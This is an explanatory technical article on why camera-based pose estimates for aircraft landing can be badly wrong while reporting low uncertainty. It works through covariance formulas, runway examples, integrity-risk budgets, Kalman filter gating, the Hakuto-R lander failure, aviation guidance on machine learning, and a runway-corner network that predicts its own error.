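# Wrong camera-based pose estimates that report low uncertainty

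## How a camera system computes a pose and its uncertainty

A camera-based navigation system uses images to work out a pose, which is the position and orientation of the camera or of the vehicle carrying it. A full pose has six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Robots and drones navigate this way where satellite signals are weak or absent. The method is attractive in aviation because it does not depend on other equipment. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) describes a camera landing system that does not rely on the ground transmitters of an instrument landing system or directly on satellite navigation, but has its own perception, visibility and certification problems.

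Most such systems output a pose and a covariance matrix, which gives the expected size of the errors in the pose and how those errors are correlated. The square root of each diagonal entry is the standard deviation, or sigma, of one component of the pose. If the estimated distance is 2,000 m with a sigma of 15 m, the true distance should be within 15 m of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

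Other software relies on the covariance. A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining successive measurements with a model of the vehicle's motion, gives more weight to measurements with smaller covariances. A badly wrong pose therefore does more harm when its covariance is small. *SteinPnP* (Lardinoit, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that robots that build a map as they move give overconfident camera poses too much weight, which may make the map inconsistent or cause the robot to lose track of its position. The way software computes a pose and its sigma explains fairly directly how the pose can be far off while the sigma stays small.

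### From image to pose

The usual pipeline has two stages. First, a detector, nowadays a neural network, finds keypoints in the image. A keypoint is an image point whose real-world location is known, such as the corner of a runway with surveyed coordinates. Then a solver looks for the pose from which those real-world points would appear where the detector found them. This is the perspective-n-point (PnP) problem, where n is the number of points.

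The projection function links the two stages by computing the pixel location of a point in the world for a candidate pose. For a simple pinhole camera, the point's horizontal distance from the image centre is the focal length (in pixels) times the point's sideways offset, divided by its distance ahead. With a focal length of 7,353 pixels, a point 25 m to the side and 2,000 m ahead lands 92 pixels from the image centre.

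Write $\beta$ for the pose, $X_k$ for the known location of keypoint $k$, and $y_k$ for the pixel location that the detector returned. The solver then picks

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_k r_k^\top S_k^{-1} r_k, \qquad r_k = y_k - \mathrm{proj}(X_k, \beta).$$

Here $r_k$ is the residual, the difference between the keypoint's measured pixel location and the location predicted from the pose. $S_k$ is the covariance matrix of the measured location. Each keypoint is weighted by the inverse of $S_k$, so one with a sigma of 1 pixel gets four times the weight of one with a sigma of 2 pixels. An engineer may set $S_k$ by hand, or the network may supply it, as the runway-corner detector does in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025).

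Each keypoint contributes two measurements, one horizontal and one vertical. Four runway corners therefore give eight measurements for six unknowns, two more than needed. If an inertial sensor supplies the orientation, only the three position coordinates remain unknown, which leaves five spare measurements. The position estimate also becomes more precise. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* that in a nearly head-on view, moving along the approach path and pitching the nose shift the pixels in almost the same way, so a solver that has to estimate both can hardly distinguish them.

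Because the projection involves a division, the minimisation has no simple closed-form solution. Common solvers start from a guess, replace the projection with a linear approximation, take a step, and repeat. They can stop at a pose that fits better than nearby poses but isn't the best overall. Chen, Eaton and Rosen (2026), in *PnP*, present a solver that computes more than ten poses a second and returns a proof that each is the best fit overall. They say it is the first scalable solver to do this for the maximum-likelihood form of the problem. This removes one source of wrong poses, but the proof covers only the fit to the points the detector supplied. If one of those points is in the wrong place, the best-fitting pose is still wrong.

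### From pixel noise to a covariance

The standard covariance comes from the same straight-line approximation. Let $H$ be the Jacobian of the projection at the estimated pose: a table of how many pixels each measurement moves per metre or per degree of change in each pose component. Let $S$ be the matrix that holds all the keypoint covariances, and suppose the detector's errors are a vector $\varepsilon$ of Gaussian noise with covariance $S$. Least squares turns these pixel errors into a pose error of

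$$\Delta\beta = (H^\top S^{-1} H)^{-1} H^\top S^{-1} \varepsilon.$$

This is a fixed matrix times $\varepsilon$. The covariance of such a product is the matrix times $S$ times the matrix transposed, and after cancellation only one factor survives:

$$P = (H^\top S^{-1} H)^{-1}.$$

*Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) derives the covariance this way and compares it with two slower methods. One adds simulated noise to the keypoints and solves for the pose again hundreds of times. The other samples poses by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a general technique for exploring a probability distribution. On a laptop processor, the formula took 0.4 milliseconds and the alternatives took between 53 and 311 milliseconds, depending on the number of samples. The formula is therefore the clear choice for a system that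 has to keep up with a video stream.

The formula contains $H$, which describes the geometry, and $S$, which describes the noise that a person or a network assumed, but it does not contain the residual. The measured points enter only through the pose at which the solver evaluates $H$. Two sets of keypoints that lead to the same pose, with the same $S$, therefore get the same covariance, even if one set fits that pose perfectly and the other fits it badly.

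General-purpose regression software often multiplies the covariance by a factor that grows with the residuals. The formula here has no such factor. With only two more measurements than unknowns, the factor would be nearly useless anyway, because it would vary widely from frame to frame by chance.

Two scaling rules follow, which Bruvik and colleagues work out for runways. Sigma is proportional to the assumed pixel noise, and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of keypoints, provided the added points spread over the runway. Neither rule depends on whether the points are correctly placed, so adding keypoints shrinks the covariance even if the detector has put them on the wrong piece of tarmac.

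### A runway 50 metres wide

Bruvik and colleagues simulate a camera with a 25 mm lens and 3.4 micrometre pixels, which gives a focal length of 7,353 pixels, and a runway 50 m wide. In a simplified case with the same camera and runway width, suppose the orientation is known and the camera looks straight down the runway from 2,000 m. The detector measures the left and right edges at the near end, each with 1 pixel of noise. The two unknowns are the distance and the lateral offset from the centreline.

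The runway spans 7,353 × 50 / 2,000 = 183.8 pixels. The solver computes the distance by dividing 367,650 by the measured width. At this range, a one-pixel change in width changes the distance by about 10.9 m. The width is the difference between two noisy edge positions, so its sigma is √2 pixels, and the distance sigma is about 15 m.

If the detector places one runway edge 20 pixels too far out, perhaps because it mistakes the border of a paved shoulder for the runway edge, the measured width becomes 203.8 pixels. The computed distance is then 1,804 m, which is 196 m too short. The sigma falls to about 12.5 m because a wider image implies a nearer runway, and distance can be measured more precisely when the runway is nearer. The error is almost sixteen times this sigma. In aviation, the result is called hazardously misleading information if 196 m is more than the operation can tolerate and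 the system still declares its output usable.

Could the residual have exposed the mistake? Not here, because two measurements determine two unknowns exactly. There is always some distance and some offset at which both edges fit to the last decimal (in this case 1,804 m and about 2.5 m off the centreline). One more measurement changes that. Suppose the detector also finds the painted centreline, again with 1 pixel of noise:

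| What the detector measures | Computed distance | Error | Sigma | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both edges correct | 2,000 m | 0 | 15.4 m | 0 |
| One edge 20 px too far out | 1,804 m | −196 m | 12.5 m | 0 |
| One edge 20 px too far in | 2,244 m | +244 m | 19.4 m | 0 |
| One edge 20 px too far out, centreline correct | 1,804 m | −196 m | 12.5 m | 8.2 px |
| One edge 20 px too far out, centreline 10 px off in the same direction | 1,804 m | −196 m | 12.5 m | 0 |

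In the fourth row, the three lines no longer fit together, and the residual is 8.2 pixels, whereas noise alone would leave about 1. The distance and its sigma are still the same as before, to the last digit, because the covariance formula does not use the residual. Detecting the fault therefore requires a separate test, such as checking the size of the residual.

In the fifth row the separate test fails too. The edge and the centreline are both wrong, but wrong in the proportion that a nearer, slightly offset camera would produce, so they agree with each other. Bruvik and colleagues put this in general form. With the noise scaled to unit size, write $v$ for the ordinary noise and $f$ for whatever error the noise model does not cover. The residual is then

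$$r = (I - H H^{\dagger})(v + f),$$

where $H^{\dagger}$ is the least-squares inverse of $H$. The matrix in front deletes every part of the error that some change of pose could have produced. That part goes into the pose estimate in full and leaves nothing behind in the residual. Spare measurements shrink the set of errors that can hide like this, but they do not empty it.

### Two poses for one flat target

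A pose estimate can also be wrong but have low reported uncertainty when no keypoint has been misread. If all the keypoints lie in one plane, two quite different poses, with the plane tilted in opposite directions, may produce almost the same image. The two poses become harder to tell apart as distance and pixel noise increase. Runway corners are coplanar, and so are the corners of AprilTags, the printed square markers that many robots use as landmarks.

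The covariance formula describes how sharply the fit worsens around one solution and carries no information about a second solution elsewhere. Lardinoit and colleagues filmed an AprilTag while the camera pitched and backed away from 2 m to 5 m. As the distance grew, the pitch estimate began to jump between two values. They had added the linear covariance to an existing solver, DLSU, which gave a single narrow peak in each frame, sometimes at the wrong value. Their own method, which represents the pose by a cloud of 100 candidate poses, showed both peaks. In simulations with ten coplanar points, DLSU found the most probable pose about 88 per cent of the time, and two other solvers found it 68 and 52 per cent of the time. The simulations deliberately included high noise and long distances, so these rates are weak evidence of how the solvers would perform in a normal approach.

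The linear formula can also overstate uncertainty. The same authors believe its covariances were noticeably too wide on indoor recordings without a flat target.

### Testing a covariance against the truth

If the true pose is known, there is a direct way to check a covariance. The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, is the error weighted by the inverse covariance:

$$\mathrm{NEES} = e^\top P^{-1} e, \qquad e = \hat{\beta} - \beta_{\text{true}}.$$

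For a single component, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is the square of the number of sigmas by which the estimate is off. If the covariance is right, its expected value is the number of dimensions, which is 6 for a full pose. Some papers, including Barrau and Bonnabel's *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2016), divide by the number of dimensions, so the expected value becomes 1. An average above the expected value means that the covariance is too small. In the example with the misread runway edge, the value for the distance estimate is about 246, compared with an expected value of 1.

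Computing the NEES requires the true pose. Researchers have it in simulation, and a precise reference system gives them a close approximation in test flights. An aircraft on an ordinary approach does not have it, so the NEES can be used for testing but not as an alarm in operation.

Calibration and sharpness describe the quality of a whole set of predictions. Calibration is how well stated probabilities agree with observed error frequencies. For example, a calibrated system's 95 per cent regions contain the true value in about 95 per cent of cases. Sharpness is how narrow the predictions are. It matters because a perfectly calibrated system can still give predictions too wide to use for landing.

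Valentin and colleagues used both measures in their 2024 comparison, on 300 random camera positions 4 to 6 km from a simulated runway. With independent Gaussian noise, the linear covariance was well calibrated. When they correlated the errors at different corners without changing the solver's assumption of independence, the predictions became sharper but overconfident. In another test, they drew a quarter of the errors from a distribution three times as wide as the one used for the rest, and the linear method was again poorly calibrated. The calibration curve alone could not show whether this was due to overconfidence or a shifted mean.

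Real detectors may well resemble that last case. Klushyn and colleagues found that a heavy-tailed distribution described their network's keypoint errors better than a Gaussian did, at least on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They still use the Gaussian version for landing because the filter that receives the result needs a covariance.

A system can also be well calibrated on average and still make rare, very large errors. If a detector misreads a runway edge by 20 pixels once in a thousand frames and otherwise behaves exactly as assumed, the average NEES for distance is about 1.25, which looks like mild overconfidence. Widening every sigma by 12 per cent returns the average to 1, but the distance estimate in the misread frame is still wrong by 196 m, with a sigma of 14 m.

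## Why a confident wrong pose is a separate hazard

A camera landing system's pose error can exceed the alert limit, the largest error that the operation can safely tolerate, for two unrelated reasons. Ordinary noise, which engineers call nominal error, may be unusually large in one frame. A measurement may also be wrong in a way that the noise model does not cover, like the runway edge that was 20 pixels out. Engineers call this a fault. Sigma determines how often nominal error exceeds the alert limit, but it is almost unrelated to how often faults push the pose error past that limit.

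### Nominal error and faults

Suppose a landing system estimates altitude with a sigma of 2 m, and the alert limit is 10 m. If there is no fault and the error is Gaussian, only an error of more than five sigmas exceeds the limit, and the probability of that is about 6 in 10 million. If a more precise camera reduces sigma to 1 m, the limit is ten sigmas out and the probability is negligible (about $10^{-23}$).

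Suppose a fault occurs in one approach in 10,000 and always shifts the altitude by more than 10 m, and the system's checks miss one such fault in ten. The probability of an undetected error beyond the limit is then 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000. This is about 17 times the fault-free figure and does not depend on sigma. Halving sigma from 2 m to 1 m therefore lowers the combined probability only from 1.06 to 1.00 in 100,000.

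Less pixel noise helps indirectly by letting a test on the residuals detect smaller faults, so the checks may miss fewer than one in ten faults. It does not help detect a fault that leaves no residual.

The probability of hazardously misleading information (HMI), a large error with no alarm, is the integrity risk. Bruvik and colleagues write it as a joint probability, which can be split up by hypothesis:

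$$P_{\text{HMI}} = P(|\hat{x} - x^*| > \ell \ \text{and no alarm}) = \sum_i P(H_i)\, P(|\hat{x} - x^*| > \ell \ \text{and no alarm} \mid H_i).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is one component of the estimated pose, $x^*$ is its true value and $\ell$ is the alert limit. $H_0$ is the hypothesis that there is no fault, and each other hypothesis describes a particular fault. In the example, $H_0$ contributes 6 in 10 million and the single fault hypothesis contributes 1 in 100,000. Designers can't list every combination of faults, so they estimate the probability of the combinations they don't check and subtract it from the allowed risk.

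This hazard requires both a large pose error and the absence of an alarm. If an alarm accompanies a large error, the crew loses a navigation aid, but the error does not mislead them. A small error without an alarm is normal operation.

### What a precision approach requires

The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists the figures that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets for satellite navigation. EGNOS broadcasts corrections and warnings for GPS. The strictest figures in the list are for the Category I precision approach, in which instruments guide the aircraft down to about 200 feet, where the pilot must see the runway or climb away.

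| Operation | Permitted integrity risk | Time to alert | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-precision approach | 1 in 10 million per hour | 10 s | 556 m | none |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 2 in 10 million per approach | 10 s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Category I precision approach | 2 in 10 million per approach | 6 s | 40 m | 35 m to 10 m |

The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding its tolerance and the warning. A later warning counts as a missed warning.

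The altitude example uses the strict end of ICAO's vertical accuracy requirement for Category I, which ranges from 6 m to 4 m in 95 per cent of cases. An accuracy of 4 m at 95 per cent corresponds to a sigma of about 2 m. The fault-free probability is almost three times the limit of 2 in 10 million, and reducing sigma to 1.9 m would bring it within the limit. This treats a whole approach as a single draw of noise, but a real approach contains many, so the requirement on sigma would be tighter. The faulted probability is 50 times the limit, and no reduction in sigma would fix it. The checks would have to miss at most one fault in 500, and even at that rate missed faults would use up the whole limit, leaving no allowance for nominal error.

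ICAO's material separates the two cases similarly. For Category I approaches with a vertical alert limit above 10 m, it accepts a system if the probability of a vertical error above 10 m is below 1 in 10 million per 150 seconds under nominal conditions, and the probability of an error above 15 m is below 1 in 100,000 per 150 seconds under degraded conditions. The European Union document explains that the degraded figure combines the probability of a failure with the probability of detecting it, and that a single fault is typically likely enough to make a monitor necessary.

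Thys, Macabiau and colleagues derive such budgets in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, showing how much worse a misleading output is than a missing one. They start from a target of one lost aircraft per 100 million approaches. About ten incidents occur for every catastrophic accident, so the target allows one incident per 10 million approaches. Half of this allowance goes to continuity, the risk that navigation stops working during the approach, and half to integrity.

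The derivation then accounts for the pilots' ability to recover. If guidance disappears in the last seconds, they can often finish the landing by eye, so the permitted continuity risk rises by a factor of 2,000. Wrong guidance may mislead them, so the permitted integrity risk rises by a factor of only 7. The navigation system is therefore allowed to lose continuity once in 10,000 approaches but integrity only 3.5 times in 10 million, so a wrong output without a warning has to be nearly 300 times rarer than no output at all.

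The same article applies these budgets to a camera. Its proposed aircraft runs two navigation solutions in parallel. One combines satellite signals with inertial sensors and a barometric altimeter, and the other replaces the satellite signals with a camera that detects the runway. The camera solution takes over when satellite navigation is out of service. Of the 3.5 in 10 million, Thys and colleagues allow 2 in 10 million for errors that the on-board monitoring must catch. They divide this between a fault-free case, in which unusually strong image noise causes the HMI, and a faulted case, in which one or more runway landmarks have a bias.

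They give 0.4 in 10 million to the fault-free case. For the faulted case the article prints 0.16 in 10 million, but they probably meant 1.6 in 10 million, which would make the two cases add up to the total. They assume that a vision fault occurs in 1.6 approaches out of 10,000, so the monitor can miss at most one fault in 1,000 using the corrected figure, or one in 10,000 using the printed one.

The assumed fault rate is the weak point in this calculation. Thys and colleagues started from an earlier proposal of 1 in 10,000 and raised it slightly to be cautious, and they acknowledge that cameras lack the decades of operational experience that satellite navigation has. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than they assume would take about 19,000 independent approaches without a fault. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the monitor would have to miss no more than about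 one fault in 6,000.

### A wrong fix inside a Kalman filter

So far the wrong pose has been the end of the story. In most vehicles it goes on into a Kalman filter, which carries an estimate and a sigma of its own from one moment to the next. When a new position measurement (a "fix") arrives, the filter compares it with the position it had predicted. The difference is the innovation. Many filters discard a fix if the innovation is implausibly large, and this is innovation gating. For a single coordinate, the test computes

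$$d^2 = \frac{(z - \hat{x})^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_z^2},$$

where $z$ is the fix, $\hat{x}$ is the prediction, $\sigma_f$ is the filter's sigma and $\sigma_z$ is the stated sigma of the fix. If both sigmas are right and the errors are independent and Gaussian, $d^2$ exceeds 6.63 only once in a hundred times, so 6.63 is the limit for a 99 per cent gate. The statistic has the same form as the NEES but uses the prediction instead of the true position, which is why software can compute it in flight.

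If the fix passes, the filter moves its estimate towards it by a fraction $K$ of the innovation, and reduces its variance by the same fraction:

$$K = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_z^2}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - K)\,\sigma_f^2.$$

Suppose a filter has a sigma of 5 m and its prediction happens to be exactly right. It then receives a camera fix that is wrong by 10 m but has a stated sigma of 0.5 m. Here $d^2$ = 100 / 25.25 = 3.96, which is under the limit, so the filter accepts the fix. Because $K$ is 0.99, the estimate moves 9.9 m away from the truth, while the filter's sigma shrinks from 5 m to 0.5 m, which leaves an error of about twenty sigmas.

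Next, a perfectly correct fix arrives from another sensor, with a sigma of 2 m. The innovation is 9.9 m in the other direction, and $d^2$ is 98 / 4.25 = 23. The gate rejects it. The table compares this with two variations, leaving out the growth of the filter's variance between fixes:

| Filter sigma before | Stated sigma of the wrong fix | $d^2$ of the wrong fix | Estimate moves by | Filter sigma after | $d^2$ of the later correct fix |
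|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.5 m | 3.96 (accepted) | 9.9 m | 0.5 m | 23 (rejected) |
| 5 m | 10 m | 0.8 (accepted) | 2 m | 4.5 m | 0.17 (accepted) |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 80 (rejected) | 0 | 1 m | 0 (accepted) |

With a realistic sigma of 10 m, the wrong fix would still have passed the gate, but it would have caused only 2 m of error, and later measurements could have corrected it. The understated sigma hardly affects the gate because the filter's own variance of 25 m² dominates the denominator, and any error of up to about 12.9 m would have passed. The harm occurs after the gate, because the understated sigma pushes $K$ almost to 1.

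The gate rejects the wrong fix if the filter's estimate is already accurate and has low uncertainty, as in the last row. But the test only measures how much the fix and the estimate disagree, not which one is wrong. It therefore accepts a wrong fix when the filter's uncertainty is high, and rejects a correct one when the filter's estimate is wrong but has low uncertainty.

Between fixes, a Kalman filter adds variance to allow for imperfectly known motion. If the 9.9 m error persists, the filter rejects the correct fix until its sigma has grown to about 3.3 m. At 1 m² of added variance per second, this takes between 10 and 11 seconds, longer than the 6 seconds that Category I allows for an alert. Better inertial sensors justify adding only 0.1 m² per second, which lengthens the time to about 105 seconds.

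That assumes the camera makes its mistake only once. If it misreads the same runway edge in every frame, each new wrong fix agrees with the estimate from the earlier ones. After ten wrong fixes, again without added variance, the filter's sigma is 0.16 m and its error is still 10 m. The filter averages the ten errors as if they were independent, but they all come from the same misread edge.

This kind of repetition is common in images. In *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, Zhu, Joerger and Günther (2022) show a photograph of a checkerboard in uneven light in which a standard corner detector visibly misplaces about half the corners it finds on the board. When they ran the detector repeatedly, the errors barely changed. They describe such errors as closer to interference than to noise, and report that sometimes more than half the measurements in an image are biased.

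They also warn that rejecting outliers can itself add risk. If 60 per cent of the measurements share one large bias, a rule that discards the minority throws away the good ones. In their account, integrity differs here from robustness, a more familiar goal in robotics. A robust system recovers from trouble and keeps delivering an estimate, while a system built for integrity has to recognise when its estimate is unreliable and stop providing it. A method that improves robustness can therefore increase the integrity risk. Their example is ORB-SLAM, a widely used program that tracks a camera while building a map. At start-up it fits two geometrical models and keeps the one with the higher score, without estimating how likely that choice is to be wrong.

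*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler gate for a simulated light aircraft, in which a Kalman filter tracks the runway landmarks in the camera image. If a new detection lies close to the previous one, the filter uses it as a correction. Otherwise, the filter substitutes its own prediction. This protects the aircraft against a single bad frame, but if the tracked position is wrong, the same rule can exclude the frames that would have corrected it.

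### Hakuto-R: correct readings discarded

The Hakuto-R lander, from the Japanese company ispace, crashed while attempting to land on the Moon on 26 April 2023 (Japanese time). Its software had rejected correct measurements in this way, although the sensor involved was not a camera. ispace (2023) published its analysis of the flight data a month later.

The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km. On the way to the landing site it passed over a cliff about 3 km high, the rim of a crater. The measured altitude rose sharply as the ground dropped away, and the gap between the measurement and the software's estimate became larger than the designers had expected. The software classified the sensor reading as abnormal and from then on discarded the sensor's altitude data. ispace had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor developed a hardware problem.

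The rest of the descent followed the plan, but at the wrong height. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 m/s when its estimated altitude was zero and its true altitude was about 5 km. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and ispace believes it then fell freely to the surface.

In *Moon Monday #129*, a newsletter on lunar exploration, Mehta says the sensor was a laser rangefinder and that it measured the drop correctly. The case shows that a gate can lock a vehicle into a wrong estimate in a real mission, but it is not evidence about the accuracy of cameras. Unlike in the worked example, no earlier false measurement had made the estimate wrong. The estimate did not allow for the terrain, so the true measurement looked like the outlier. ispace's statement does not give the software's stated uncertainty or rejection threshold, so we cannot calculate whether a wider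 sigma would have saved the lander.

ispace traces the design error partly to a change of landing site after the critical design review, which it had completed in February 2021. The company ran numerous landing simulations afterwards, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route.

### Faults without a broken part

By ispace's account, nothing on Hakuto-R had broken. The rangefinder worked, and the software followed the rule its designers had given it. Likewise, a camera system can mistake the border of a paved shoulder for the runway edge even though its lens is clean, its processor is running correctly, and its network is producing the output its training led to. In navigation, a fault occurs when the measurement error departs from the noise model on which the covariance is based, whatever the cause.

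Thys and colleagues separate equipment failures from failures caused by the scene in their risk budget. Equipment failures include lens defects, calibration errors and bits flipped by radiation, and the manufacturer deals with them through certification and redundancy. Scene failures occur while the equipment works normally, and the on-board monitoring has to catch them. The two main kinds are detecting a landmark that does not belong to the intended runway and pairing a landmark with the wrong surveyed coordinates.

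The division is hard to apply to neural networks. Thys and colleagues assume that the measurement is correct as long as no sensor or processor has failed, and they list "feature detection errors" among the equipment failures. If a network misreads a shoulder in low sun, its measurement is wrong, but a hardware test would find no failure, and the scene only partly explains the error. It matters in practice whether the manufacturer or the on-board monitor is responsible for that error, because redundancy helps only if the duplicate fails independently. Three cameras that feed copies of the same network may all misread the same shoulder.

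A solver can stop at the wrong solution even when the measurements are perfect. Zhu and colleagues produced this error in a simulation with five noise-free, correctly identified points and a poor initial guess. They note that the residuals at a false solution can be almost as small as at the true one.

ISO 21448, a standard for car makers published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. Under the heading "safety of the intended functionality", it addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification was incomplete or because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

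Under the automotive standard ISO 21448, the detector's tendency to confuse shoulder and runway is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun or fresh tarmac that brings it out is a triggering condition. An automotive engineer could therefore say a car had no fault while a navigation engineer looking at the same measurement said it did.

The approach of ISO 21448 suits this problem, although the standard does not apply to aircraft. Testing components for reliability will not uncover a functional insufficiency, so developers have to search for the conditions that trigger it, including ones they have not yet thought of. For Hakuto-R, the triggering condition was a 3 km cliff on a route that the simulations had not represented well enough. Navigation engineers also need a probability for each fault hypothesis before they can say whether a system meets the requirement of 2 in 10 million.

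### Aviation guidance on machine learning

The ICAO figures apply to the navigation output, whatever produces it. To use a neural network under them, a manufacturer would need separate evidence for the sigma that the network reports and for the rate at which its errors fall outside the noise model. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues concluded that a network can supply a distribution to express its confidence, but that no tools existed to guarantee the integrity of a position computed this way.

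European rules for such components are still at the proposal stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The document proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety, and its summary of the proposal contains no integrity figure for a learned component. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 alongside a proposed third issue of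 its concept paper on AI.

Industry is writing a more technical standard alongside the regulators. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that produce aviation standards, has worked since 2019 on guidelines for developing and assuring airborne equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

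The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The usual process checks that software meets its written requirements, but nobody writes requirements for each of a network's learned weights. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also treats systems that learn their behaviour as a new challenge. As of 28 September 2026, the agency had no draft policy on aircraft certification open for comment, on machine learning or any other subject.

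*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), published a month later, examines a system that uses machine learning to align an aircraft with the runway, a case close to camera landing. "DAL A" is the most demanding level of design assurance, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The report builds its safety case as a structured argument from stated premises, and uses the runway system to identify risks and ways of reducing them.

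## A runway-corner network trained to report its own error

In 2025, Valentin and colleagues at Stanford University and A³, an Airbus company in California, trained a neural network that locates runway corners and outputs a sigma, the standard deviation of its error, for every corner in every image. A constant sigma, which an engineer can measure once for a laser rangefinder, suits such a network less well because its error depends on the picture. A corner may be sharp in one image and a grey smudge in the next, so a single sigma would be too large for the first and too small for the second.

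### Eight coordinates and eight sigmas

The network receives a 224 × 224 pixel crop containing the runway. A standard image-recognition network, already trained on other pictures, turns the crop into a coarse grid of features. A small added layer computes four heatmaps, one per runway corner, with a score for each grid cell. The softmax function converts each heatmap's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the corner's estimated coordinates are the weighted average of the cell positions. If two neighbouring cells have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the estimate lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second. This operation, known as soft argmax, can therefore give coordinates much finer than the grid, and even finer than one pixel.

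Another layer pools the same features into eight more numbers, a horizontal and a vertical variance for each corner. An exponential function keeps the variances positive.

The network learns to predict the variance rather than computing it from the spread of the heatmap. If a heatmap had two peaks, one on the runway corner and one on the corner of a paved shoulder, soft argmax would place the predicted corner somewhere between them. The variance would be large only if the network had learned to associate such images with large errors.

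### Why a truthful sigma gives the lowest loss

The training images come with the true position of each corner, but nobody can label an image with its true sigma. The network has to learn sigma from its own errors, and the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, makes this possible. For one coordinate with error $e$ and predicted variance $v = \sigma^2$, the negative logarithm of the Gaussian probability density is, apart from a constant,

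$$\ell(v) = \frac{e^2}{2v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln v.$$

The first term grows when sigma is small compared with the error. The second grows with sigma itself, so the network cannot escape the first term by declaring everything uncertain. (Valentin and colleagues credit the logarithm with penalising overconfidence, but it is the first term that does this.)

Now take all the images that look equally difficult to the network, so that it has to give them the same variance. If their mean squared error is $M$, the average loss is $M/(2v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln v$. Its derivative is

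$$-\frac{M}{2v^2} + \frac{1}{2v},$$

which is zero at $v = M$. The best variance is the mean squared error, including any part of the error that is a constant bias.

For images with a root-mean-square error of 2 pixels, a sigma of 2 gives an average loss of 1.19. A sigma of 4 gives 1.51 and a sigma of 1 gives 2.00, so halving sigma raises the loss more than doubling it does. At a sigma of 0.2 the loss is above 48. Training therefore penalizes a badly overconfident sigma heavily, but only if the error occurs in a training image.

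The loss printed in the 2025 paper differs from this formula only in omitting the factor of one half on the logarithm. The average loss per coordinate is then $M/(2v) + \ln v$, which is lowest at $v = M/2$. A network that minimised it exactly would output sigmas too small by a factor of √2, and its 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value only about 83 per cent of the time. These figures follow from the printed formula, which may simply contain a misprint, and the code could well include the missing half.

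### The test on runway images

Valentin and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset of runway images with labelled corners, and report 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images. They compared soft argmax with a more conventional output stage, in which fully connected layers compute the coordinates directly from the features. They tried both on three standard backbones, the image-recognition networks that supply the features:

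| Backbone | Mean error with fully connected layers | Mean error with soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 px | 0.80 px |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 px | 0.65 px |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 px | 0.50 px |

All the models processed between 30 and 60 images a second on a consumer laptop.

These pixels are probably larger than the camera's. The original images measure about 3,000 × 2,000 pixels, and if the runway did not fit in the crop, the researchers halved the resolution until it did. After one halving, an error of 0.8 pixels in the crop is 1.6 pixels in the original image. They also chose each crop to contain the whole runway. An aircraft would need another detector to find that crop, and the test does not include that detector's errors.

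For the ResNet18 version, they drew a calibration curve, which plots the share of true coordinates that fall inside the predicted intervals against the share that should. The curve lay close to the diagonal but showed slight overconfidence. The typical sigma was about 1 pixel. They suggest increasing every sigma by about 20 per cent for safety-critical applications. If that is the right correction, the original 95 per cent intervals contained about 90 per cent of the true coordinates.

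The 20 per cent widening is also some evidence that the code used the correct loss, without the printed version's missing half. A network trained with the printed loss would need a widening of 41 per cent, and probably more, because errors on new images tend to exceed those on training images. However, training rarely reaches the exact minimum, and other explanations are possible.

The paper describes a random 80/20 split of the dataset, although the image counts don't match those percentages. A random split is likely to put pictures of the same runway in both sets, so good calibration on 1,261 images may be weak evidence of how the network would perform at an airport it has never seen. A widening factor chosen on the validation images will also make the curve fit those images almost by construction, so checking the factor requires a third set. Valentin and colleagues call for further validation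 on real-world images.

### Adding sigmas to a finished detector

Training position and sigma together can leave the network with poor positions and a large sigma in difficult images. For an error $e$, the gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the predicted position is proportional to $e/\sigma^2$, so an image with a large sigma has little influence on the positions the network learns. Joint training also changes the detector, so an aircraft manufacturer may have to repeat tests that the detector has already passed.

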